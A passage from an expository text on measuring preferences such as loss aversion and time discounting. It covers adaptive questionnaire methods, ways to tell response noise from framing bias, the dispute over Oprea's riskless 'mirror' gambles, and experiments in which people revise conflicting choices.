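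Simpler adaptive methods can't recover from a mistake, because they narrow the range of possible values with each answer and never return to the part they have discarded. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019) explains how badly an early mistake can distort the results. For example, suppose a woman's λ is 3, the possible range is 0 to 4, and the first question in effect asks whether her λ is above 2. If she answers wrongly, the method will search only below 2 from then on, however carefully she answers the rest. If people answer each question wrongly one time in ten, about 65 per cent of them will make at least one mistake in ten questions.

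### Picking the question and knowing when to stop

To score a question, the software can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an answer moves the probabilities. It is the sum, over the possible values of λ, of

p_new · log₂(p_new / p_old),

and the software averages it over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The unit is the bit, the information in an error-free answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The gamble on winning 15 euros or losing 10 scores 0.53 bits at the start. A gamble on winning 15 or losing 5 scores nothing, because people with either λ should accept it. Once the person has accepted the first gamble, repeating it would score only 0.21 bits, since she will probably accept again.

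The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, but the designer can also stop once the probabilities favour one value strongly enough for the decision. In the example, the software could repeat the gamble until one answer leads the other by two. It would need 2.4 questions on average and pick the wrong λ 1.2 per cent of the time. Asking everyone three times and taking the majority answer would require more questions and be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it for consistency would satisfy the stopping rule without providing new information.

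### DOSE and DEEP

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this loop called DOSE. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans paid according to their choices, DOSE was faster than the other methods and gave more accurate and more stable estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk and time. A faster questionnaire gives people less time to get tired, but its speed doesn't show how well they concentrate on each question.

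A method that picks up passing moods would give different results later. In the survey that Chapman and colleagues described in 2019, the same people answered the same questions twice, six months apart, and their loss aversion was nearly as stable as their risk aversion and patience.

DOSE also estimates how consistently each person chooses, so researchers don't have to drop everyone who gives contradictory answers. This is a considerable advantage when surveying the general population. According to Chapman and colleagues, two of the three earlier studies that measured loss aversion in representative samples lost more than 70 per cent of participants because of missing or inconsistent answers.

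Allowing for inconsistent choices also changed one of their conclusions. With DOSE, people with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse, but a measure based on price lists showed no link. When Chapman and colleagues restricted the price-list data to people whose DOSE choices were consistent, a similar link appeared. Meissner and colleagues had also found that, once their model allowed for random answers, people with high test scores were less risk averse.

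Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, developed a similar method called DEEP. It treats mistakes as more likely when two options are close in value. If the options are worth U₁ and U₂ to someone, the probability that she picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(U₁ − U₂))),

where δ here stands for how reliably she chooses, not for a discount factor. With δ = 0.88, a person with λ = 1 accepts the gamble on winning 15 euros or losing 10 about 90 per cent of the time. If the prize is only 11 euros, she accepts it 61 per cent of the time. This is more realistic than a fixed rate, and it fits the Wharton students, whose contradictions were mostly between schedules with similar scores.

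DEEP also uses other people's answers to estimate each person's preferences. Suppose a man's own answers give a λ of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, while λ in the population averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for him is 1.8, which is closer to the population average because his few answers are less precise than the population distribution. If he answers enough questions to reduce his own standard deviation to 0.25, the estimate rises to 2.7. Using other people's answers reduces the effect of careless ones, but it makes someone with unusual preferences look more typical than he is until he has answered many questions.

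Toubia and colleagues tested DEEP online against a price-list method. For attitudes to risk, the two methods took about the same time, but DEEP was significantly better at predicting how much people said they would pay for gambles that neither method had used. For attitudes to time, the predictions were equally good, but DEEP was significantly faster. Each DEEP questionnaire took about three minutes on average. Predicting new answers is a harder test than fitting old ones, but the new answers were also stated preferences, so the test could miss a bias that affected both sets.

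The gambles in the 2019 DOSE survey all had even odds, so they were easy to understand but couldn't show whether people distort probabilities. DEEP varies the odds and estimates this distortion too. It also lets λ take any value in a range, whereas an early version of DOSE considered only a short list of values. Neither method needs much computing power during the interview. Toubia and colleagues work out every possible path in advance and store the results in a table. For ten questions with two options each, the table would have 1,023 entries.

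### Treating some answers as wrong

Instead of giving every value a probability, software can keep a set of values that fit the answers and remove those that don't. Contradictory answers are a problem for this approach because they may leave nothing in the set. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*, solve this by giving each answer a binary variable, which is 1 if the software treats the answer as wrong and 0 otherwise. If answer j implies that a driver's hour is worth at least r_j kroner, the condition on its value w becomes

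w ≥ r_j − M·z_j,

where z_j is the binary variable and M is a number so large that the condition has no effect when z_j is 1. A further condition limits the share of answers that the software can treat as wrong.

For example, a driver's four answers imply that an hour of her time is worth more than 10 kroner, more than 20, less than 40 and more than 45. No value fits all four. If the software may treat one answer in four as wrong, it can drop "more than 45", which leaves a range of 20 to 40 kroner, or "less than 40", which leaves anything above 45. It can keep both ranges for now and use the next question to test one against the other.

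The software still has to recommend something before it knows the exact value of the driver's time, so Bertsimas and O'Hair have it choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. Suppose the driver can take a toll road, which takes half an hour and costs 40 kroner, or an old road, which takes an hour and costs 20. If an hour of her time is worth w kroner, the trips cost her 40 + 0.5w and 20 + w in total. If w can't be more than 60, the worst cases are 70 kroner for the toll road and 80 for the old road, so the software recommends the toll road, even though the old road would be better if w were 30.

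This rule acts cautiously for a loss-averse user, who would mind a bad recommendation more than she would enjoy an equally good one, but it doesn't remove loss aversion from her answers. If loss aversion makes her answer every question about paying as if her hour were worth 10 kroner instead of 20, the software can't detect the error and may rule out 20. The rule would also be too cautious for a loss-tolerant user.

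Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, apply worst-case reasoning to prospect theory. Their questions narrow down how a decision-maker values gains and losses and how she distorts probabilities. The method then calculates how much cash would make a risky investment acceptable to her under the least favourable description of her preferences that her answers leave possible. Loss aversion increases this amount because the method treats it as part of what she wants. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic questions. Such tests can measure how well it narrows down preferences of the assumed kind, but not how well people cope with the questions.

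Chen and Liu object that worst-case methods have paid little attention to response errors. Their alternative estimates a person's utility function and the amount of noise in her answers at the same time. It doesn't assume a formula such as x^ρ, but it assumes that more money is never worse, that the slope of the function stays below a limit, and that each extra euro adds no more than the one before. The last assumption excludes people who enjoy risk. Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision-maker. The model also assumes that errors don't depend on the gamble, so if people consistently overvalue gambles with large prizes, the method would treat that as part of their utility function.

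### Follow-up questions about course schedules

An adaptive method can also correct a questionnaire that people have already filled in. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, designed one for the course system that Wharton adopted. They note that students in the Wharton experiment gave values to only half of the 25 courses on average, and seldom adjusted the points for pairs of courses. Their system trains a separate model on each student's incomplete form to predict how much she would value any schedule, then asks her which of two schedules she prefers. After each answer, it retrains the model and picks the next pair of schedules in less than a second.

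Students can answer as many follow-up questions as they like, including none. To get more out of each answer, the system adds schedules one at a time to a ranked list, much as the meal service ranked its dishes. Ranking five schedules takes at most 8 comparisons and settles the order of 10 pairs, while ranking ten takes at most 25 and settles 45. The model also applies information about one schedule to similar ones. Soumalias and colleagues say that some earlier methods would have needed more than a hundred thousand questions per student because they ignored such similarities.

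In simulations by Soumalias and colleagues, asking each student ten follow-up questions raised the average value of students' schedules by 7 to 11 per cent, and the value for the worst-off student by 17 to 29 per cent. Even one question brought a significant gain. The researchers generated the students' true preferences and the mistakes on their forms, using data from the Wharton experiment to make both realistic. The gains also held up when they varied the rate of reporting mistakes.

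The simulation can't show how real students would respond to the extra questions. The Wharton students seem to have made some mistakes in direct comparisons even without an algorithm choosing the pairs. Some students would also skip the extra questions. If those with the least accurate forms were the most likely to skip them, the worst-off students would gain less than the simulation suggests.

### Wrong models, priors and early mistakes

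Adaptive questions can produce wrong estimates if the model that selects them is wrong. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is proportional to money and her λ is 2, but she treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were 42 per cent. She then values an even chance of 30 euros or nothing at 12.60 euros. In a model without probability distortion, this low valuation would look like curvature in her value function, and ρ would be estimated at 0.8. If she is also indifferent about an even chance of winning 20 euros or losing 10, λ would be estimated at 2^0.8, or 1.74. More questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 1.74, even though her true λ is 2.

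A designer can look for this problem by fitting several models to the same answers. In 2019, Chapman and colleagues fitted a model with a different reference point, and it predicted only 53.5 per cent of choices correctly, while their preferred model fitted 88 per cent. Their finding of widespread loss tolerance also held under several changes to the utility function. Some data sets give less robust results. Chapman and colleagues report that in the population study by von Gaudecker and colleagues, the median λ ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the estimation method.

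When researchers disagree about which model is right, they can choose questions that help decide between the candidates. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Imai and Camerer did this with models of time preference. A designer who doesn't know whether her users' discounting is hyperbolic or follows the β-δ model could do the same before estimating anyone's k or β. This leaves fewer questions for measuring each individual, so it makes more sense in a pilot than in every questionnaire.

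The prior can also exclude a person's true λ. If it gives no probability to λ below 1, a loss-tolerant person can accept one losing gamble after another without the estimate ever falling below 1. A wide prior avoids this, but a precise estimate then usually requires more answers. A prior based on students would set the starting estimate of λ too high for many other people, and a short questionnaire might not correct it.

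Even when the software allows for mistakes, an early one leads it to ask less useful questions. In the example with two possible values of λ, each mistake uses up two questions, the one answered wrongly and another to cancel it out. The software will also be overconfident if it assumes too low an error rate. If a person makes three mistakes in ten rather than the assumed one, accepting the gamble twice raises the probability that her λ is 1 to about 84 per cent, not the 98.8 per cent the software would report. Estimating each person's consistency, as DOSE does, reduces this overconfidence, but a handful of answers isn't enough to measure consistency precisely.

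Adaptive questionnaires also make fatigue harder to detect. The options tend to become harder to choose between as the software narrows down the answer, so people may contradict themselves more towards the end because of that difficulty or because they are tired. Designers can't fully randomise the order, since earlier answers determine which questions come next, but they can ask everyone the same few questions and randomly place these early or late.

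The order of the answer options also needs randomising. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two trillion dollar Market* (2026) describes a trial with 10,000 clients of a robo-advisor, a company that uses software to recommend investments. The order of options in its risk questionnaire affected clients' risk scores and investment decisions. If an adaptive questionnaire always lists the safer option first, any tendency to pick the first option will look like caution in every answer.

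Allowing for random mistakes also does not remove a shift in one direction. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* reports a survey of 1,037 people in which prompts about topics such as age and race changed which political candidates people chose on individual questions, but did not significantly change how unstable the answers were. Software that estimated the error rate from repeated answers would have produced a similar rate with or without the prompts, and would have treated the shifted choices as what people wanted.

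## Testing whether inconsistency is bias or noise

A driver might decline to pay 5 kroner to save ten minutes, then accept the same offer twenty questions later. She may have made a mistake, or the two trips may be worth about the same to her. If she declines whenever the question mentions an extra charge and accepts whenever it doesn't, the wording is more likely to be the cause. A survey designer can tell these cases apart with five checks, which add only a few questions.

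### Five checks

An exact repeat comes first, because it shows how much answers vary when nothing in the question has changed. If people get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability e, independently each time, two answers to it differ with probability

2·e·(1 − e).

If people err on one answer in ten, two answers to the same question will differ 18 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent of people will change their answer at least once over five repeats. The error rate also depends on the question. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) analysed 948 problems in which people chose five times in a row between the same gamble and sure payment. More people changed their answer at least once when the gamble's payouts varied more widely (a correlation of 0.53). A survey that repeats only its easy questions will therefore understate the noise in the hard ones.

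The second check offers an option that is plainly worse than the alternative, such as a trip that is both slower and more expensive. The two trips can't be almost equally attractive, so a driver who picks the worse one has probably misread the question or stopped paying attention. Someone answering at random would pick it half the time, so if 4 per cent of drivers choose it, about 8 per cent may be answering that question at random.

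The third test checks for a cycle among three options. A person who answers at random produces one only a quarter of the time, so most careless people pass. Careful people can also produce a cycle by mistake. Suppose everyone ranks three dishes in the same order and gets one answer in ten wrong. About 9 per cent will produce a cycle, and nine out of ten of those cycles will run in the same direction, because a single mistake in comparing the best dish with the worst is enough to create one. Cycles that mostly run in one direction therefore don't prove a bias. But if a customer repeats all three comparisons and produces the same cycle, it is unlikely to be an accident, and she may be judging one pair by taste and another by price.

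For the fourth check, the designer swaps gain and loss wording while keeping the outcomes the same. The travel assistant can describe the choice between two trips once as paying 5 kroner to arrive ten minutes sooner and once as saving 5 kroner by arriving ten minutes later. Suppose 20 out of 100 drivers choose differently under the two wordings. If both wordings are equally easy to understand, random slips should move about as many drivers towards the faster trip as away from it. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so it points to a framing bias. If one wording is more confusing than the other, that alone can produce an uneven split.

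The last check delays both payments by the same amount, which shouldn't change the answer of anyone who discounts at a constant rate. If many people switch to waiting when both payments are distant and few switch the other way, they are either present-biased or doubtful that the later payment will arrive. Roughly equal numbers switching each way would suggest noise.

### When random answers lean one way

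These checks would be enough if noise always cancelled out. It often doesn't, because a scale or a price list has ends. Take a woman whose λ is 1, and give her a list on which the possible answers run from 1 to 4. She answers carefully 70 per cent of the time and picks at random the other 30 per cent. Her random answers average 2.5, so her average estimate is

0.7·1 + 0.3·2.5 = 1.45.

A respondent with a true λ of 1 who sometimes answers at random can look loss averse, because random answers pull everyone's average towards the middle of the range the designer chose. Repeating the exact question would reveal the noise, since her two answers would differ about half the time. Her median answer would still be 1, and a list running from 0 to 2 would bring her average down to 1 as well. On the original list, the same pull would lower the average of someone with a true λ of 3 to 2.85.

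Moving the range of the list is another useful test. If the estimate follows the middle of the list, noise is producing at least part of it. Other features of the procedure may also affect the estimate. In *An Effective and Simple Tool for Measuring Loss Aversion*, L'Haridon, Webb and Zank (2021) had people pick the best gamble from a whole set and found a median λ of 1. They suspected that earlier, higher estimates depended on how researchers had asked.

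### Gambles with the risk taken out

People may also give answers closer to the middle because a question is hard, even when they are trying. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested for this by removing the risk from gambles while keeping the same description. He showed people 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contained 25 dollars and 10 contained nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, the computer added up the contents of all the boxes and divided by 100, so the same boxes paid 22.50 dollars for certain. Anyone who valued the mirror at another amount was making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

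Oprea studied two well-known anomalies. The first is the fourfold pattern: people pay more than the average payout for an unlikely gain and less for a likely one, and with losses they do the reverse. In prospect theory, this happens because people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The second is loss aversion. To measure it, Oprea gave people a list of gambles with even chances of a loss and a gain. The loss was fixed at 10 or 15 dollars while the gain rose by 2 dollars per row, and Oprea looked for the row where people started to prefer the gamble to nothing.

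Among the 184 people in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in the riskless mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. Someone who required an 18-dollar gain to accept a 10-dollar loss in the mirror had turned down a certain 3 dollars in the previous row, where the gain was 16 dollars. People who made larger errors of this kind in the mirrors also departed further from the average payout in the lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 82 per cent of people showed the anomalies in the mirrors, and 14 per cent showed them only when there was risk.

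Oprea concludes that much of what economists have called a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make because gambles are hard to value. In a result directly relevant to questionnaires, having people name a price instead of filling in a price list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### The dispute over the boxes

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed the original result to a confusing experiment. In the instructions, 75 per cent of participants incorrectly answered at least one multiple-choice question about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

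In a post on Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21 per cent of people in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, such as putting a higher value on a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars than on a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. This is the plainly-worse-option check applied to valuations, and 12.4 per cent failed it even among people who had made no comprehension errors. Simonsohn's explanation for the anomalies also applies to the woman with λ = 1. A 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars is worth 2.50 dollars on average, and most of the values on the list are higher than that, so careless people will seem to overvalue it. They will seem to undervalue a 90 per cent chance, which is worth 22.50 dollars on average, because most of the values on the list are lower.

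In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects to the use of the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, both anomalies still appear in the mirrors when the mean is used instead. About three quarters of all errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in mirrors are still correlated with similar departures in lotteries. He also points out that he wrote the comprehension questions to teach people the rules, and that they made fewer mistakes as they went along.

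The reply shows that some people who passed the questions still misvalued the mirrors, but it doesn't rule out carelessness as the reason. Random answers shift the mean but can leave the median unchanged. They also tend to err in one direction. On a list from 0 to 25 dollars, a random value for the 10 per cent chance is too high nine times out of ten. For gambles with chances of 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent, random answers would err in the direction prospect theory predicts more than 80 per cent of the time, so a figure of 75 per cent is not surprising. As Data Colada notes, carelessness could also explain the link between mirrors and lotteries, because a person who answers one set carelessly is likely to answer the other carelessly too.

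A simple choice avoids much of this problem. If people choose between 2.50 dollars for sure and a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars, random answers push the result towards an even split, which looks like no preference. Experiments using such choices disagree. Data Colada describes one by George Wu, who co-wrote the comment, in which people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider (2023) in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

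For *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues ran new experiments on this question with more than 4,000 people. They emphasised that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and separately checked whether each person had understood this. Where people weren't confused, the anomalies were much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. This supports the critics, though the anomalies were different: reluctance to take favourable gambles over small sums, and a tendency to switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one when the chances of winning shrink by the same proportion in both.

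Both sides agree that measurement error can look like a bias and that earlier researchers paid it too little attention. They disagree about how much of it there was in simpler, older experiments, and the critics have the better evidence on that point. A survey designer has reason to worry either way, because a form as confusing as the boxes can produce loss-averse answers from people who face no possible loss.

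### Impatience without any waiting

The same idea applies to time. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, had 500 people value delayed payments and also immediate payments that the experimenters "shrank" by 4 per cent a given number of times. A payment of 50 dollars shrunk 12 times is worth 50·0.96¹², or 30.64 dollars. Nobody had to wait for it, so neither temptation nor distrust of a later payment could affect how people valued it.

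People still produced the hyperbolic pattern, undervaluing amounts that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing amounts that had shrunk many times. For example, suppose a person's answer lies a fifth of the way from the correct value to a middling 25 dollars. She will say 43.40 instead of 48 for 50 dollars shrunk once, and 6.30 instead of 1.62 for 50 dollars shrunk 84 times. If each step were a month, she would seem to discount by 13 per cent over the first month but by only 2.4 per cent a month over seven years, although the true rate was 4 per cent throughout.

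Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrunken payments and got a β of 0.85. That is a larger markdown than the one the Rotterdam students applied to real delays, and here it consisted entirely of mistakes. People's errors on the shrunken payments also predicted their choices about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34. Two other findings strengthen the case. Writing the amounts or delays as algebra made people's answers about real delays more hyperbolic, and people who were confident in their choices discounted at a nearly constant rate.

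The date-shift check avoids this problem. The gap between today and next month is one month, as is the gap between twelve and thirteen months from now, so a person who misjudges the gap should misjudge it the same way both times. Enke and colleagues report that complexity does not distort estimates of present bias from such shifts, and they recommend these estimates over ones based on the curve of a person's answers. When answers curve but pass the date-shift check, a designer should suspect that the questions were difficult before suspecting present bias. All of this concerns money, and it doesn't explain why people exchanged their fruit for crisps when the snacks arrived.

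### Asking people how sure they are

A designer might ask people whether they found a question difficult. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, did this in experiments with more than 3,000 people. After people valued a gamble, the researchers asked how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a 1-dollar window around their answer. People expressed some doubt about more than 80 per cent of these decisions.

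The answers people doubted were closer to the middle. Where people expressed no doubt, the median answer showed essentially no distortion of probabilities. People were also more likely to change the answers they doubted when asked the same question again, and both doubt and the pull to the middle grew when the researchers made the gambles harder to work out. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* also links doubt to cycles in choices over time, and reports that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

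Bernheim and colleagues show why a doubtful answer isn't necessarily a mistake. When asked why they felt unsure, people most often said that they couldn't know what the gamble would pay. Others found the options nearly equal, or thought there was more than one reasonable way to look at the choice.

In their reply, Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. When people gave not knowing the payout as the main reason for their doubt, 74 per cent of the time they said it had made them unsure which option was best for them, which is what the original question was meant to measure. Enke and Graeber also accept that doubt is not a general test for mistakes, since confident people are often wrong. The doubt question takes a few seconds and can show a designer which questions to simplify, but it does not justify overruling the answers.

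### Changing an answer on purpose

In an experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), many subjects gave different answers to the same question even though they knew it was being repeated. They can't have changed their answers merely because they had forgotten the first one or failed to recognise the question. This casts doubt on the assumption behind all the checks so far that a changed answer is a failure of some kind.

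People may answer inconsistently because they want a mixture of the options. If only one of three choices, picked at random, counts, someone who chooses a gamble twice and the sure money once has a two-in-three chance of playing the gamble. In expected utility theory she can't gain from this, because a mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two. But suppose she has two ways of judging the options and can't decide between them. By the first, the gamble is worth 10 and the sure money 4, and by the second these values are reversed. If she goes by the worse of the two judgements, each option is worth 4 to her, but an even mixture is worth 7 by either judgement, so she has a good reason to answer inconsistently.

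Another explanation is that the choice was hard and people resolved it differently each time. Enke and Graeber cite the same paper among the evidence that people are less consistent when the options differ more in what they pay in each case. We can't tell the two explanations apart from changed answers alone, so a designer needs to be careful about treating those changes as errors. For example, a customer who is asked three times by a meal service to choose between fish and curry may pick fish twice and curry once because she wants that mix. Software that assumes she has one fixed favourite would treat the curry as a mistake and send her fish every time.

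The service can find out whether the customer wants variety by adding a button for "some of each". If she uses it, the service should keep that answer. It can also tell her whether only one of her three answers will count, for a single meal, or each will determine a different meal. People often reason differently about these two cases, and most questionnaires don't include this information.

### Which remedy fits

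Asking people the same question again brings the average closer to the truth when their repeated answers vary in both directions, they avoid the plainly worse option, and the average stays the same when the designer moves the range of answers. It won't help the woman with λ = 1, because her random answers keep her average at 1.45.

For her, and for anyone who picks the slower and more expensive trip, the designer should simplify the task. The designer can replace a price list with single choices, cut the number of attributes, and explain how to answer as carefully as the options themselves. Using smaller numbers may not be enough, since the anomalies remained when Oprea described his gambles with 4 boxes instead of 100. If an apparent bias shrinks once people understand the task, the task's difficulty was causing at least part of it.

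Correcting for a bias makes sense only when swapping the wording or shifting the dates moves answers in one direction, and by more than they move when the identical question is repeated, among people who understood the question. Correcting without this evidence can introduce an error. Suppose the woman with λ = 1 truthfully says that she wants 20 kroner to give up an hour. An analyst who divides her answer by 1.45 to remove her supposed loss aversion will wrongly value her hour at less than 14 kroner.

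## Settling conflicts between a person's answers

A designer who knows that wording shifts people's answers in one direction must still choose which answer to act on. For example, a travel assistant choosing a route needs a single value for an hour of the driver's time, even if the driver would pay little to save an hour but demand a lot of money to lose one. The most direct way to choose is to show people their conflicting answers and let them decide.

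### Showing people the conflict

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tried this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices between retirement investments. The researchers described the same choice in several ways. One screen showed two investments as a series of 50-50 chances over the years, and another showed them with the chances already multiplied together. The share of students who chose one of the investments was 25 per cent on the first screen and 43 per cent on the second.

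When a student's choices conflicted, the software showed both and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could then change one choice, both or neither. Of the 596 students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. They made their choices consistent in 46 per cent of the conflicts they saw. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

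On average, the revisions moved towards riskier investments, but the students' taste for risk may not have changed. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates taste from response noise, and found that the variance of the noise fell by about 70 per cent while average risk aversion hardly changed. If most students prefer the riskier investment, removing mistakes makes risky choices more common. No single description of the choices predicted what students would finally choose, so using one description couldn't replace the revision procedure. Nor did students generally move towards what they had chosen in the simpler descriptions.

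In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between gambles. One rule was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. People endorsed a rule by agreeing to let it make a choice for them, possibly for real money. They then made their own choices, in which they could break the rules. On average, about 85 per cent of people endorsed each rule, but those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't.

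In 468 cases, a student endorsed a rule and then broke it. Students changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. When they resolved a conflict, they therefore kept the rule about 3.6 times as often as they kept their original choices.

### Whether the prompt creates the consistency

Students may revise their answers because they think the researcher wants them to. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students about pairs of choices that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9 per cent of those. This suggests that people rarely change their answers just because someone asks about them. But the test can't detect pressure to be consistent, because the answers it used were consistent already. Students whose choices conflicted did face some of that pressure, because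 they read on screen that they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way in another. The researchers now recommend "and".

Nielsen and Rehbeck used a better check by also offering students the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". On average, only about 10 per cent of students endorsed each reversed rule. When those students broke a reversed rule they had endorsed, they changed their gambles to fit it in 20 per cent of cases and dropped it in 35 per cent. Some people will evidently change their answers to fit even an absurd rule, though less often than they will for a sensible one.

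The difference disappeared in a follow-up with 500 people online, which tested a rule called independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should still prefer A when there is a fixed chance that a third gamble will replace whichever one she picks. People changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to conform to independence as to drop it, while those with higher scores did each about equally often. For this rule at least, the revisions could reflect compliance or confusion as easily as agreement.

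In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) redesigned the experiment to be more neutral. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They also described the gambles so that students could see when they might regret a choice, and let everyone revise every choice. Among 237 students in Bonn, about 70 per cent of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that the student kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it, and the rest were mistakes.

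The reversal is striking, but the new design has the opposite bias, towards counting violations as deliberate. It counts a violation as a mistake only if the student changed her gambles. A student who never endorsed the rule and changed nothing is counted as breaking it on purpose, although she may just have been tired. Herweg and colleagues also picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, and they left out the rule about choosing from A, B and C. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found that students changed their gambles in 78 per cent of conflicts with that rule.

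The type of rule seems to explain much of the disagreement. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: the one about choosing from A, B and C, and the one against circular choices. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more complicated rule even when someone points it out.

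A designer can therefore trust people's revisions more when the conflict is simple. The travel assistant might tell the driver, "You accepted this trip here and declined it here", and ask whether she wants to change one answer, both or neither. Keeping an answer should take as many clicks as changing it, and she should be able to say that the trips are equally good.

### Whether there is an answer to find

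Even when people revise their answers freely, the new answers may not reflect preferences they already held. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices, students said in 46 per cent of responses that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both reasons as signs that students had come closer to their considered preferences, but the second could also mean that the questionnaire had produced new ones. Comparing the study's two sessions doesn't settle which reading is right. Among students who saw the same sums both times, 72.5 per cent of choices matched across sessions before revision and 77.7 per cent after it, a much smaller improvement than within sessions.

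Psychologists and economists have argued about this for decades, often over the preference reversal that Shi studied, in which people choose the gamble they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the other one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971, and again in 1973 among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

If people have a latent preference that error hides, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a further question may show which. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between the gambles and sure sums. Suppose a woman prices the likely gamble at 16 yuan and the long shot at 22. Offered either the long shot or a sure 18 yuan, she takes the 18, so judged by her choices, 22 was too high. Overpriced long shots alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, and circular choices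 for only about a tenth. These results suggest that a designer should trust the choices and ignore the prices, but only if choices are the right standard, which the test assumes. Someone who took the prices as the standard would conclude that the woman was wrong to accept 18 yuan.

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but discover them only through thought and experience. Most people have never priced a gamble, so their first attempts may be a poor guide to what they want. This fits an experiment by Cox and Grether (1996), in which reversals became much rarer when people priced gambles repeatedly in an auction. If Plott is right, answers given after practice should take priority over first answers.

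However, practice may teach people to copy the market rather than follow their own tastes. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the previous round's market price. In the experiments with repeated risky choices that Benjamin and colleagues review, people's choices generally moved towards standard theory but usually still departed from it substantially. Practice is also hard to get for the most important decisions, since few people choose a pension more than once or twice.

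Slovic and Lichtenstein came to believe that people often have no preference until a question makes them construct one. Someone choosing between two gambles looks mainly at the chance of winning. Someone pricing a gamble starts from the prize, which is also a sum of money, and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. This account led them to predict the reversals before they tested for them, which counts strongly in its favour. The account also fits the person who gave the same greeting three very different ratings.

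The view that people construct their answers seems to fit less well with the Americans whose measured loss aversion barely changed in six months. But people who construct their answers in the same way each time will also look stable if the question stays the same. All three accounts may be right about different things. A man probably knows whether he likes coffee, can learn which wines he likes, and may have no price in mind for a wetland until he answers a survey about it.

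The designer's task depends on which account applies. If people already have a preference, she needs the format that measures it most accurately, and if they have yet to discover it, she needs to give them practice. If they construct it, she can only help them do so in a balanced way, for example by showing the gain and loss wordings together. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001) tested this with choices between risky programmes or treatments, described in terms of lives saved, lives lost or both. When people saw both wordings, the share who took the risky option was between the shares for each wording alone. Druckman treated the result as a preference free of framing. McNeil and colleagues claimed only that the combined wording draws attention to both the good and the bad, which is a safer claim because the combined wording is also a frame.

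### Ranking options only where the answers agree

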